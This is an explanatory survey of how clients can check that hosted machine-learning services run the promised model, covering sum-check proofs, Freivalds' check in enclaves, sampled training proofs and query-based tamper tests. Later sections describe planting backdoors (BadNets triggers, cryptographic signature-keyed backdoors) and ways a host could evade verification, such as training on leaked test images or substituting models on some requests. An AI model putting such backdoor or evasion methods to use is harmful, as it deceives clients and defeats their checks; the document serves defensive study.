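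This check requires log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens), which hosts have become reluctant to supply. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log probabilities, and only for a few models.

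### Working out which method a host has used

Google's clients didn't even know what kind of model they were using. Yao and colleagues partly worked this out. Between October 2016 and February 2017, they ran 119 datasets, each with two classes, through six platforms: the five in the table and Automatic Business Modeler (ABM), which, like Google's platform, made every choice for the client. They trained each model on 70% of a dataset and tested it on the rest.

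Two of the datasets were artificial and had only two features, so Yao and colleagues could plot the results in two dimensions. The classes formed two concentric circles in one dataset and were separated by a straight line in the other. Yao and colleagues asked the services to label 10,000 points on a grid, then coloured each point by its label. Google's border between the classes was round on the circles and straight on the other dataset, so Google had evidently chosen its method to suit the data. ABM's border was also straight on the second dataset but rectangular on the circles, which suggests a decision tree.

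Most real datasets have too many features to plot, so for each dataset the group trained a classifier to tell from predicted labels and accuracy figures whether a method was linear, meaning that it draws a straight border, or non-linear. The training data came from methods the group had chosen itself, run on its own machines and on the three platforms that allowed a choice. This worked well on 64 of the 119 datasets. On the others, the two kinds of method gave results that were too similar to tell apart.

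For those 64 datasets, Yao and colleagues concluded that Google had used a linear method on 39 and a non-linear one on 25, and that ABM had used a linear method on 44. They couldn't confirm this with the companies, which kept such details secret, but their technique scored above 0.96 out of 1 on test cases where they knew the method. The technique identifies only the broad family a method belongs to, so a client using it would probably not have noticed if Google had replaced one non-linear model with another.

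According to its documentation, Amazon used logistic regression, which is linear, but its decision boundary on the circles dataset was curved. Yao and colleagues suspected that Amazon was adding some non-linear technique or using a different classifier.

The most likely explanation, though this too is an inference, is the binning that Tramèr and colleagues had run into. AWS's *Data Transformations Reference* recommends binning for features whose relationship with the target isn't linear. With a separate weight for each bin, the model's total becomes a step function of the first feature plus a step function of the second. The equation of a circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = r^2$, also adds one term for each feature, so a logistic regression on bins can approximate a circle in small steps. Tramèr and colleagues had copied an Amazon model trained on concentric circles with binning switched on, and a logistic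 regression on the bins matched it on every input they tested. A client who compared Amazon's answers with those of a logistic regression without binning would have wrongly accused Amazon of running a different kind of model.

### Control, performance and risk

Yao and colleagues also measured how much clients gained by making more of the choices themselves. They scored each model by its F-score, an average of precision and recall that reaches 1 only when both are perfect. For comparison, they ran scikit-learn, a free software library, on their own machines.

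| Platform | What the client controls | Average F-score, default settings | Average F-score, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Nothing | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Google | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Amazon | Settings of one classifier | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| BigML | Classifier and its settings | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| PredictionIO | Classifier and its settings | 0.672 | 0.828 |
| Microsoft | Data preparation, classifier and its settings | 0.655 | 0.837 |
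| scikit-learn | Data preparation, classifier and its settings | 0.672 | 0.839 |

With the best settings, platforms that gave users more control scored higher, and Microsoft's service nearly equalled the local library. But the last column overstates the advantage of platforms with more settings, because Yao and colleagues picked the best result for each dataset by its score on the test data. Microsoft had more than 1.7 million attempts and Google only 119, one per dataset, so part of the gap between them is luck.

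Control also brought the risk of choosing a poor configuration. When the group applied one configuration at a time to all the datasets, Microsoft's average F-score ranged from 0.49 to 0.75. The choice of classifier accounted for more than 80% of that spread. Testing three of Microsoft's classifiers at random and keeping the best gave 0.76 on average, only 5% below the result of trying them all.

On the fully automatic platforms, the host could choose a poor method for the client. Yao and colleagues compared these platforms with a simple rule of training a logistic regression and a decision tree with default settings and keeping whichever did better. The rule beat Google on 43 of the 64 datasets where they could infer its method, and ABM on 48.

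A low score was therefore poor evidence that a host had served the wrong model. The client's own choice of classifier could easily explain a low score on Microsoft's platform. Google chose the classifier automatically, which could also explain a low score, and did not state which algorithm it had used, so the client had no stated algorithm to compare the model with.

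## 2017 to 2019: the cheating host and the first proofs of computation

By 2017 researchers were asking whether a host might run the wrong model on purpose. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) described a "lazy" host that saves money by answering with a simpler model, such as a network with one layer instead of several. They also considered malware on the host's machines, which might make a digit reader always get one digit wrong or make a face-recognition system admit an intruder.

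They named no host that had done either. They argued that the host gains from cheating and the client can't tell. A large cloud company may be unlikely to cheat, because it would be risking its reputation for a modest saving in computing. But that risk deters cheating only if clients have some way of catching it.

In *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (2019), Canim, Kundu and Payne of IBM suggested that intermediaries might cheat too. In one of their examples, a firm claims to process text with Google's language model BERT, which turns each text into 768 numbers, but really uses a cheap home-made model that produces 50. They also pointed out that Google still guaranteed the uptime of its newer machine learning engine but not its accuracy.

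Canim and colleagues describe an easy test for a client that can reach both the host and the supplier directly. The client sends the same inputs to both and compares the answers. This doesn't help when the client suspects the supplier itself.

For that case, Ghodsi and colleagues wanted the host to return a mathematical proof with each batch of answers. The proof had to be short, take less work to check than the computation took to run, and not require too much work from the host. They rejected two other kinds of evidence because each relies on something the client can't confirm. Special security chips require trust in the manufacturer. Timing the host's answers requires exact knowledge of its hardware, and a host can defeat the test by secretly speeding up its processor.

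### The network as integer arithmetic

SafetyNets works only on networks built entirely from additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The numbers run from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and any result of $p$ or more is replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 101$, for example, 60 + 50 is 9. Mathematicians call such a system a finite field.

Weights are usually decimals, so the client multiplies each by a constant and rounds the result. With a constant of 16, a weight of 0.69 becomes 11. The weighted sums in each layer then need no further change, but the non-linear steps do. ReLU compares each number with zero, and comparisons are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so SafetyNets squares each number instead.

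Repeated squaring makes the numbers very large. In a network that read digits on noisy backgrounds, scaling both inputs and weights by 16 gave values of up to $1.3 \times 10^{15}$. These fit when $p = 2^{61}-1$, which allows positive values up to about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. Scaling by 64 gave values of $5.6 \times 10^{21}$, which would have wrapped around and made the answers wrong.

The method uses polynomials because two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points of the field. If the host sends a false polynomial and the client compares it with the true one at a random point, the two values almost certainly differ, as long as $p$ is much larger than $d$.

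### Sum-check, round by round

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, uses this fact to check a long sum. For example, suppose one unit of a network has inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and weights 1, 3, 2, 4. The host claims that the weighted sum is 1 + 6 + 6 + 16 = 29.

First, label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits $x_1$ and $x_2$. The polynomial $1 + 2x_1 + x_2$ then gives the four inputs, and $1 + x_1 + 2x_2$ gives the four weights. Their product is

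$$g(x_1, x_2) = (1 + x_1 + 2x_2)(1 + 2x_1 + x_2),$$

and the host's claim is that the values of $g$ at the four positions add up to 29. The check takes two rounds, one for each variable. All the arithmetic is modulo 101.

In the first round, the host adds up $g$ over $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, leaving $x_1$ as a variable, and sends the client the result, $g_1(x_1) = 7 + 11x_1 + 4x_1^2$. The client checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 7 + 22 = 29$. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes $g_1(5) = 162$, which is 61 modulo 101. This reduces the claim about four terms to a claim about two, that $g(5,0) + g(5,1)$ equals 61 modulo 101.

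In the second round, the host sends $g_2(x_2) = 66 + 28x_2 + 2x_2^2$, which should equal $g(5, x_2)$. The client checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 66 + 96 = 162$, which is again 61. It picks another random number, say 3, and computes $g_2(3) = 168$, or 67. It then computes $g(5,3)$ itself from the inputs and weights and gets $12 \times 14 = 168$, which is also 67, so it accepts.

Now suppose the host claims 30. The values of the true $g_1$ at 0 and 1 don't add up to 30, so the host sends a false polynomial whose values do, such as $7 + 12x_1 + 4x_1^2$. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at 0. When the client picks 5, the host has to defend a remaining sum of 66, though the true sum is 61. It must send another false polynomial in the second round, and the client will detect the mismatch when it calculates $g(5,3)$ itself.

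A cheating host escapes detection only if the client picks a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance over both rounds is at most 4 in 101. With $p = 2^{61}-1$, that limit is about 2 in a billion billion. The client must not reveal its random number until it has the host's polynomial, because a host that knew the number could choose a false polynomial with the right value at that point.

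With four terms the client saves no work. But each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. According to a ZKProof tutorial (2020), the client does a small amount of work per round and evaluates $g$ once at a random point. The host does a constant multiple of the work needed to compute the sum without a proof.

### From the output layer back to the input

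A network contains millions of such sums, and those in later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how to chain sum-checks together, starting from the output. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, found a fast version for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. After multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, a host needed only 0.03 seconds more to produce the proof.

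SafetyNets combines Thaler's method with a new sum-check for the squaring steps. The client sends a batch of inputs, and the host returns the raw scores from the last layer. (The client converts these to probabilities itself, because that step isn't a polynomial.)

Let $Z$ be the table of scores, $W$ the last layer's weights and $Y$ the values that entered the layer, so that $Z = WY$. As in the small example, each table has a polynomial that reproduces its entries, written $\tilde{Z}$, $\tilde{W}$ and $\tilde{Y}$. The client evaluates $\tilde{Z}$ at a random point $(q, r)$. If the host computed the layer correctly, then

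$$\tilde{Z}(q, r) = \sum_j \tilde{W}(q, j)\,\tilde{Y}(j, r),$$

where $j$ runs over the layer's inputs. This is a sum of products like the one above, and the client and host run sum-check on it. At the end, the client needs the value of $\tilde{W}$ at one random point and the value of $\tilde{Y}$ at another. It knows the weights, so it computes the first value itself. It can't compute the second, because it has never seen $Y$, so it takes the host's word for the moment.

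The numbers in $Y$ are the squares of the previous layer's sums, so another sum-check turns the host's claim about $\tilde{Y}$ into a claim about those sums. The client treats this claim as it treated the one about $\tilde{Z}$. The client and host repeat these two steps for each layer, back to the input. The client has the input, so it can check the last claim itself. If any check fails, the client rejects the whole batch.

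The proof is short because the host never sends the values inside the network. By the formulas in *SafetyNets*, the host and client exchange about 154 numbers to check a layer of 2,000 units on a batch of 2,048 inputs, while the layer produces more than 4 million.

### What SafetyNets achieved

Ghodsi and colleagues tested a three-layer network on handwritten digits from MNIST and a four-layer network on speech sounds. The digit network was 99.4% accurate and the speech network 75.22%. Networks with square activations were about as accurate as the same networks with ReLU. The paper calls these accuracies state of the art, which somewhat overstates them. It also cites a technique that SafetyNets can't handle, with an error of 0.45% on the digits, compared with 0.63% for SafetyNets.

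On the speech network, they found that the client could check the proof 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network itself. Producing the proof added 5% to the host's running time, and the two exchanged less than 8 kilobytes for a batch of 2,048 inputs. The client's chance of missing a wrong answer was below one in a billion.

The savings depend on large batches. To evaluate $\tilde{W}$ at a random point, the client must go through all the layer's weights, which takes roughly as much work as running one input through the layer. A client with a single photograph to classify would therefore save little or nothing.

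The 5% also leaves out the slowdown from switching to finite-field arithmetic, which SafetyNets requires, because the comparison is with a host that already runs the network that way. In Thaler's tests, multiplying two matrices of 1,024 rows took 2.17 seconds with ordinary integers and 9.11 seconds in a field.

Most clients in 2017 could not use the method, for two reasons. First, the network had to use squaring as its activation function and combine neighbouring values by adding them. Most image classifiers used ReLU and often took the largest value instead, so their owners would have had to train new networks. Second, the client had to know the network's weights. A developer who had uploaded its own model would know them, but Google's clients had never seen the weights of the models they used.

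### Freivalds' check

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoided both restrictions by trusting a small part of the host's hardware. Some processors can set aside an enclave, an area that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor can sign a statement identifying the code the enclave is running, and a remote client can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

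A host could run the whole network in an enclave, but enclaves were slow. Using Intel's enclave, SGX, Tramèr and Boneh classified 16 images a second with the small network MobileNet, compared with 900 on a graphics processor (GPU). Slalom therefore gives the matrix multiplications to the GPU, which the client does not trust, and has the enclave check the results. The enclave does the remaining steps itself, so ReLU causes no difficulty. In the image classifier VGG16, the non-linear steps make up only about 1.5% of the work on an ordinary processor.

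The enclave checks the GPU's results with a method that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the enclave asks for the product of

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The right answer is $\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$, but the GPU returns $Y = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$. To check it, the enclave picks a random vector $r$, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

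- $Wr = (5 + 12,\ 7 + 16) = (17, 23)$, so $X(Wr) = (17 + 46,\ 51 + 92) = (63, 143)$.
- $Yr = (19 + 44,\ 43 + 102) = (63, 145)$.

The second entries differ, 143 against 145, so the enclave rejects the product. It never had to multiply $X$ by $W$.

The error of 1 in the last entry makes the two sides differ by the second entry of $r$, so the check misses it whenever that entry is 0. With $r = (1, 0)$, for example, both sides equal (19, 43). If the enclave draws each entry from only 0 and 1, it misses this error half the time. Drawing from a million values cuts the chance to one in a million, and checking again with a fresh $r$ cuts it to one in a trillion. These are upper limits on the chance of missing any wrong product, wherever its errors are, and a correct product always passes.

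Freivalds' check saves more work as the matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices with $n = 1{,}000$ rows and columns in the ordinary way takes $n^3$, or a billion, multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes $3n^2$, or 3 million.

The GPU must not have access to $r$ in advance. If it had access and $r$ was (1, 2), it could return 45 and 49 in the last row instead of 43 and 50, and the false row would pass because $45 + 2 \times 49 = 143$.

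The check also requires exact arithmetic, because ordinary rounding differences would make an honest GPU fail it. Slalom rounds the model's numbers to integers and works in a finite field, as SafetyNets does. (A later system, described in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), uses a variant that tolerates small differences.)

### Slalom's shortcut and its speed

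When the enclave has just one input to process, a layer may multiply a single vector by $W$. With $n = 1{,}000$, that takes a million multiplications. Computing $Wr$ for the check takes just as many, so the enclave saves no work by checking the layer instead of computing it.

Tramèr and Boneh solved this by computing $Wr$ once, in advance, and keeping both it and $r$ secret inside the enclave. In the example, the enclave stores (1, 2) and (17, 23). When it sends the input (3, 4) and gets back (43, 51), it computes $3 \times 17 + 4 \times 23 = 143$ and $43 + 2 \times 51 = 145$. The two results differ, so it rejects the answer. At $n = 1{,}000$, this check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

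Tramèr and Boneh prove that using the same secret $k$ times raises the chance of a missed error by a factor of $k$ at most. They ran each check twice, which put the chance at about one in a trillion per layer, so after a million uses it would be at most about one in a million. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) object in *Maverick* that the stored secret leaks as queries accumulate. Their system replaces it with public tables and fresh random choices, and lets a laptop check a language model of 400 billion weights.

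Slalom ran MobileNet 3.6 times as fast as the enclave alone, and 6.4 times as fast after Tramèr and Boneh removed some of its non-linear steps. The speedup was 6.6 to 14.4 times for a family of deeper networks called ResNets, and as much as 20.3 times for VGG16. VGG16 gained so much partly because its weights take up about 550 megabytes and the enclave had only 128 megabytes available. The precomputed secrets for the whole network took up 36 megabytes. Rounding to integers lowered VGG16's accuracy from 71.0% to 70.6%.

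These gains are over a slow baseline. With the standard MobileNet, Slalom raised the rate 3.6 times, from 16 images a second to about 58, while the unchecked GPU classified 900. A host would have needed about fifteen times as many machines to offer the guarantee at the same volume.

SafetyNets was much slower still. Tramèr and Boneh put its speech network at about 13 inputs a second on a laptop, and ran the same network at more than 3,500 a second in their enclave on a desktop computer. A client that checked proofs 82 times as fast as that laptop ran the network would check about 1,100 inputs a second. The comparison is rough because the machines differ, but it suggests that a client with a good processor and ordinary software could have run this small network faster than it could check the proofs.

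Slalom's speed depended on assuming that the hardware is secure, which Ghodsi and colleagues had refused to do. By 2018, researchers had broken into SGX enclaves using traces that a program leaves in the processor's memory and timing. An attacker who extracted the secret vector could use the trick with 45 and 49. Tramèr and Boneh considered most attacks that use these traces a minor concern because a neural network performs the same operations whatever its input, but they conceded that a truly secure enclave might require a new processor design.

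The enclave and the GPU also have to be close together. Checking one VGG16 classification moves more than 50 megabytes between them, so a client couldn't easily take the enclave's place over the internet.

### Checking a training run by sampling

A host could also cheat clients who paid for training. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a host that bills for 10,000 rounds of training after running only 1,000. The client receives a model with the right architecture and can't tell how much training it had.

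Proving the whole training run would have taken far too much computation, so VeriML requires proofs of only a few rounds, chosen at random. The host computes a short code from the weights at each round and sends the client all the codes when training ends. The client chooses which rounds to check only after receiving the codes, because otherwise the host could run those rounds and skip the rest.

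If the host skipped 30% of the rounds, 10 samples would catch it with a probability of 97%, and 14 with over 99%. The probability depends heavily on the share of rounds skipped and hardly at all on the length of the run. A host that skipped only 1% would usually go undetected with 14 samples, though it would also save very little computation.

For a small digit-reading network, the host needed 16.7 seconds to prove one round that took 1.5 seconds to run. Checking the proof took the client 1.2 seconds, not much less than running the round, so the client saves time mainly by checking only a sample of rounds. Fourteen checks and the initial setup would take the client about 50 seconds, while running 10,000 such rounds itself with the same software would take more than four hours.

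VeriML's proofs reveal nothing about the weights. This protects the host from a client who checks the work, keeps the model and refuses to pay. SafetyNets could not prevent this because its client knows the model from the start. In VeriML, the host encrypts the trained model before sending it, and a blockchain payment goes through only when the host releases the key.

### What a proof covers

A valid proof ties an answer to a particular input and a particular set of weights, which a hash reported by the host does not do. SafetyNets relies on the client knowing the weights to make this link. In Slalom, the enclave can send each answer with a commitment, a short code that fixes which weights it used without revealing them. A client can then confirm that it gets the same model as everyone else, or the same one as last month.

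The proof applies to the integer version of the model, which may not behave exactly like the original. The difference was small for the image classifiers of 2018 but is larger for some language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the answers of a model with 32 billion weights, which takes 41 to 50 times as much work as computing them. The integer version's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time.

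A proof also does not show that the model is any good. Ghodsi and colleagues say in a footnote that SafetyNets cannot catch the model's own mistakes. VeriML shows that the host ran the training steps on the agreed data, but that data may contain errors. If an intruder plants a backdoor before the client records the weights, every answer the backdoor produces will pass the check.

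## 2017 to 2022: altered models and tests by chosen queries

Work in 2017 considered a host that saved money by running a worse model, whose extra mistakes a client might notice. A more careful attacker could change the stored model so that it still passed every test the client was likely to run. The first proofs of computation could expose such a change to a client who knew the original weights, but few clients could use these proofs. From 2018, researchers worked on tests that needed less computation, using a handful of queries whose answers were likely to change if the weights did.

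### Changes that ordinary tests miss

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a client who pays an outside firm to train a network. The client specifies the architecture, gets the weights back and accepts them if the network does well on images the client has held back. A dishonest trainer can add images that contain the trigger and have false labels to the training data, so that the network learns to mislabel images with the trigger as well as to do the real task.

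On handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in one corner. Gu and colleagues trained 90 such networks, one for every pair of true and false digits. The error on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell, while the networks gave at least 99.9% of marked images the attacker's label. On American road signs, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Three networks, each with a different sticker, classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unaltered network. The group also put a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

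An attacker can also replace a model after an honest developer has trained it. Gu and colleagues found a model in the Caffe Model Zoo, a website where people shared trained networks, whose file did not match its published hash. The page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch, so apparently nobody was checking. The owner had probably updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries had no hash.

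Some alterations need no trigger. He and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign network so that it misread 98.6% of stop signs and classified other signs as before. A second version classified 87.3% of stop signs as 100 km/h limits. Because the network classified more than 40 kinds of sign, a client who sent a few random images could easily miss the change, though one who tested each kind separately would find it quickly.

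Compression is the alteration a host has most reason to make, because it saves storage and computing. In *Deep Compression*, Han, Mao and Dally (2015) compressed the VGG-16 network 49-fold by removing the weights closest to zero, making the remaining ones share a small set of values, and packing the result into a compact code. This left 7.5% of the connections and shrank the file from 552 megabytes to 11.3. They also retrained it along the way, and their results show its error falling from 31.50% to 31.17%, so a client who compared accuracy would have preferred the compressed model. He and colleagues cite this compression but misreport the 0.33-point gain in accuracy as a loss.

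### Which inputs react to a change

In the setting that He and colleagues study, the customer still has the original model and can compute the right answer to any query. The problem is to find queries whose answers will differ if someone has changed the weights.

Write the model as $f(W, x)$, where $W$ is the weights and $x$ the input, and suppose an intruder adds $\Delta w$ to the weights. If the change is small, then

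$$f(W + \Delta w, x) \approx f(W, x) + \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W}\,\Delta w.$$

The derivative, or gradient, records how far the output moves for a small change in each weight. The customer doesn't know $\Delta w$ but can choose $x$, and so looks for an input with a large gradient. He and colleagues measure this by the sensitivity

$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2,$$

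which is the sum of the squares of all the gradient's entries, one for each pair of an output and a weight.

The small logistic regression used earlier, with weights 1 and −1 and no intercept, shows the idea. Its output moves by $f(1-f)x_2$ for each unit of change in the second weight. Suppose an intruder changes that weight from −1 to −0.9:

- At the input (5, 1), the model is almost certain, with $f = 0.982$. The gradient is 0.018, so the answer moves by only 0.002.
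- At (0, 1), $f = 0.269$ and the gradient is 0.197. The answer moves by 0.02.
- At (1, 1), $f = 0.5$ and the gradient is 0.25. The answer moves by 0.025, and since this input lies exactly on the border between the two labels, the smallest change can decide the label.

Inputs that the model finds easy are therefore poor tests, and most ordinary inputs are easy.

The derivation has a gap because He and colleagues treat the change in the output as proportional to the size of the gradient, but the change also depends on the direction of $\Delta w$. If the intruder raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the two effects cancel at (1, 1) and the answer stays at 0.5. A large gradient therefore makes a visible change likely but not certain. Any single query misses changes in some directions, which is one reason to send several.

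To make a test image, the customer starts with an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels in small steps that increase $S$. Every pixel stays within the valid range, and the procedure stops before the picture looks noticeably different so that the host can't recognise it as a test. In their experiments, He and colleagues calculated $S$ only for the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that all existing attacks changed that layer.

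### Picking a small set

In a network with ReLU units, many units output zero for any given image. The next layer's weights on those units multiply zero, so an intruder could change them by any amount without changing the answer to that query.

He and colleagues therefore choose images that between them switch on as many units as possible. They generate about 100 sensitive images and pick the one that activates the most units. From the rest, they pick the image that activates the most units still uncovered, and they repeat this until they have enough. Suppose three candidates would add 4, 8 and 3 new units. The procedure takes the second. (Finding the best possible set is a hard problem, so they settle for this step-by-step choice.)

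On a face-recognition network, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 units. The other 800, about a fifth, stayed inactive for all ten images, so the tests would miss a change confined to the weights leading out of those units.

### Results by type of attack

He and colleagues counted an alteration as detected if the altered model returned a different top label for at least one query. The table shows the detection rate, in per cent, when the host returned only the top label.

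| Alteration | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 94.1 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.68 | 99.97 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Stop signs misread as one particular sign | 97.90 | 99.97 | 100 | 100 |
| Weights cut from 32 bits to 8 | 50.29 | 84.68 | 95.23 | 99.14 |

Ordinary images did far worse. A test with two of them detected the first stop-sign attack 10.6% of the time. Compression was the hardest alteration to detect, although it lowered the network's accuracy by about 3.6 points.

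More informative answers made detection much easier. When the host returned its three most likely labels in order, one query was always enough to detect any of the four alterations. When it returned probabilities rounded to two decimal places, one query detected the compression only 71% of the time, because the top probability was usually close to 1 and rounding hid the difference.

In another test, He and colleagues added random noise to some of the weights in a one-layer face classifier. When the noise affected 1% of the weights, they detected more than 95% of the changes.

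These rates measure how reliably different sets of queries exposed a few particular alterations. They do not estimate the share of all possible alterations the method would catch, since a real attacker can choose one the experiments did not include.

He and colleagues report no false alarms, because an unchanged classifier gives the same answer every time. This holds if the host always does the arithmetic in the same way, but different processors can round slightly differently, which might flip the label of an input close to a border. The customer also has to make new test images after every legitimate update. He and colleagues do not cover attacks on the software that runs the model, which they leave to other protections such as secure enclaves.

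### Testing the borders directly

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, designed their tests for hosts that return only a label. A model divides its inputs into regions, one for each label. Changing the weights moves the borders between regions, and an input changes label if a border passes over it. The best test inputs, which they call markers, are therefore those closest to a border.

They compared four ways of choosing markers. The simplest takes ordinary test images at random. The second uses images of pure noise, with every pixel randomly black or white. Training constrains the borders between labels less in regions far from real images, so a small change to the weights can move the borders a long way in those regions. In the third, the model's owner shifts every weight slightly at random and keeps the test images whose labels change. The fourth alters test images just enough to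 push them across a border.

The experiments used 100 markers per method on three small digit-reading networks, altered by quantization, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 new images, or embedding a watermark (a hidden proof of ownership). Each alteration changed the labels given to fewer than 2% of the ordinary images. The fourth method did best on average, with up to 86% of its markers changing label. On the simplest network, up to half of the third method's markers changed label after retraining.

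The noise images came second overall, and anyone who knows the input format can make them. Google's early clients, who never saw their models' weights, could have sent noise images on the first day, saved the labels and repeated the test every month. Like the online shop's saved scores, the labels would have shown only whether the model had changed since the first day.

On a network with a published backdoor, about 45% of noise images changed label, compared with about 5% of ordinary images. If each image had an independent chance of changing label, ten noise images would detect the backdoor 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images.

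Le Merrer and Trédan also looked for the smallest change they could detect. They set all weights below a threshold to zero and raised the threshold step by step. At a threshold of 0.004, the network's accuracy on 10,000 test images changed by 0.02 points, but none of the 100 markers changed label, whether they were ordinary images or came from the weight-shifting method. At 0.003, the weights were different but no test image revealed the difference. Some other input might have, but there are too many possible images to try them all.

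They then tested five large image classifiers, including VGG-16, with 10,000 photographs of faces and found the same pattern. Neither the chosen markers nor ordinary images revealed the smallest alteration. Only the chosen markers revealed the next smallest, and larger alterations changed the classifiers' answers for up to 15 times as many chosen markers as ordinary images.

### Checks for people without the model

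The best of these tests require the original weights, which the owner has but most clients do not. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) is designed to let anyone who pays for a hosted model check it. The developer gives a copy of the model and some sample data to an independent verification server, which produces test inputs and records the label its copy gives each one. A client buys a small set of these pairs, sends the inputs to the host's endpoint and compares the labels. Each set is used only once, so the host can't save the correct labels and replay them.

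The server makes its test images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a code and rebuild the image from it. The server changes the code gradually until the model gives the rebuilt image a different label, which locates a border between two labels. It then generates images with random changes of about that size, so that they fall close to the border on either side, and keeps those that look natural. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a licensed model that the developer supplies as a sealed program.

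Wang and colleagues tested the method against three kinds of backdoor. With two images, it detected over 93% of alterations to a digit classifier, 97.9% of those to a classifier of small photographs, and nearly 100% of those to a face classifier. With five images, it detected all of them, and all the compressed models too. When the test images all came from one class, it needed seven images.

PublicCheck also compares its images with sensitive samples on a compressed classifier of small photographs. Two of its images detected the compression 98% of the time, compared with about 84% for two sensitive samples.

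The comparison also suggests that a host may be able to recognise sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues rebuilt images with an autoencoder and measured how much each one changed, since images with unnatural pixel patterns are harder to rebuild. This simple detector identified over 91% of images altered pixel by pixel, as sensitive samples are, but under 2.3% of PublicCheck's. They then trained an altered model on leaked test images and their correct answers. After training on 1,000 images per class, it passed more than 80% of new sensitive samples but fewer than 2% of new PublicCheck images.

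Clients who use PublicCheck don't need a copy of the model, but they must trust a server that has one. They rely on the server to hold the right copy and to keep its test images secret from the host. This is still better than accepting a hash from the host, because the server's operator need not profit from a false result. However, the developer must give a copy to an outside organisation, and a company that keeps its weights secret may refuse.

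### What eight queries are worth

All three groups rely on the same arithmetic. If each query reveals a change with probability $p$, and the queries are independent, then $s$ queries reveal it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^s.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 8$, this is $1 - 1/256$, or 0.996. To reach 99%, a client needs 7 queries if $p$ is 0.5 and 459 if $p$ is 0.01, so the choice of queries matters a lot.

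Le Merrer and Trédan explicitly assume independence. The compression experiment by He and colleagues can be used to test this assumption, because a single query in it succeeded almost exactly half the time.

| Queries | Measured detection (%) | Predicted if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.29 | – |
| 2 | 84.68 | 75.3 |
| 3 | 95.23 | 87.7 |
| 5 | 99.14 | 97.0 |
| 8 | 99.87 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 99.96 | 99.9 |

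The queries did better than independent ones would, probably because the selection procedure picks a second image to activate units that the first left at zero, so the two test different weights. PublicCheck has no such procedure, and its results can be closer to those expected from independent queries. With its least precise setting, one image detected 30.3% of alterations and five detected 84.3%, while five independent images would be expected to detect 83.6%.

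This is reassuring only for alterations like those in the experiments. A client doesn't know which alteration it faces, and some may not change the answer to any query in the set. Suppose half of all alterations change the answer to every test query and the other half change none. Eight queries then detect an alteration with probability 0.5, the same as one query, instead of the 0.996 expected if the queries were independent. The host that trained on leaked test images is a practical example, because whatever helps it pass one query also helps it pass the others.

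Partial substitution also increases the number of queries needed for detection. If a host uses the altered model for a random one in ten requests, even a query that always exposes that model has only a 10% chance of reaching it. Five such queries detect the substitution 41% of the time, and the client needs 29 to reach 95%.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

The worst case is an alteration for which $p$ is practically zero, whatever queries the client sends. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such alterations exist if a standard assumption of cryptography holds. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could secretly tell applicants, for a fee, which small details to change to get approved, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

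The proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original.

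The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and a client without the secret key could find such an input only by forging a signature. With the backdoors that He and colleagues detected, by contrast, retraining had also changed the network's answers to inputs without the trigger.

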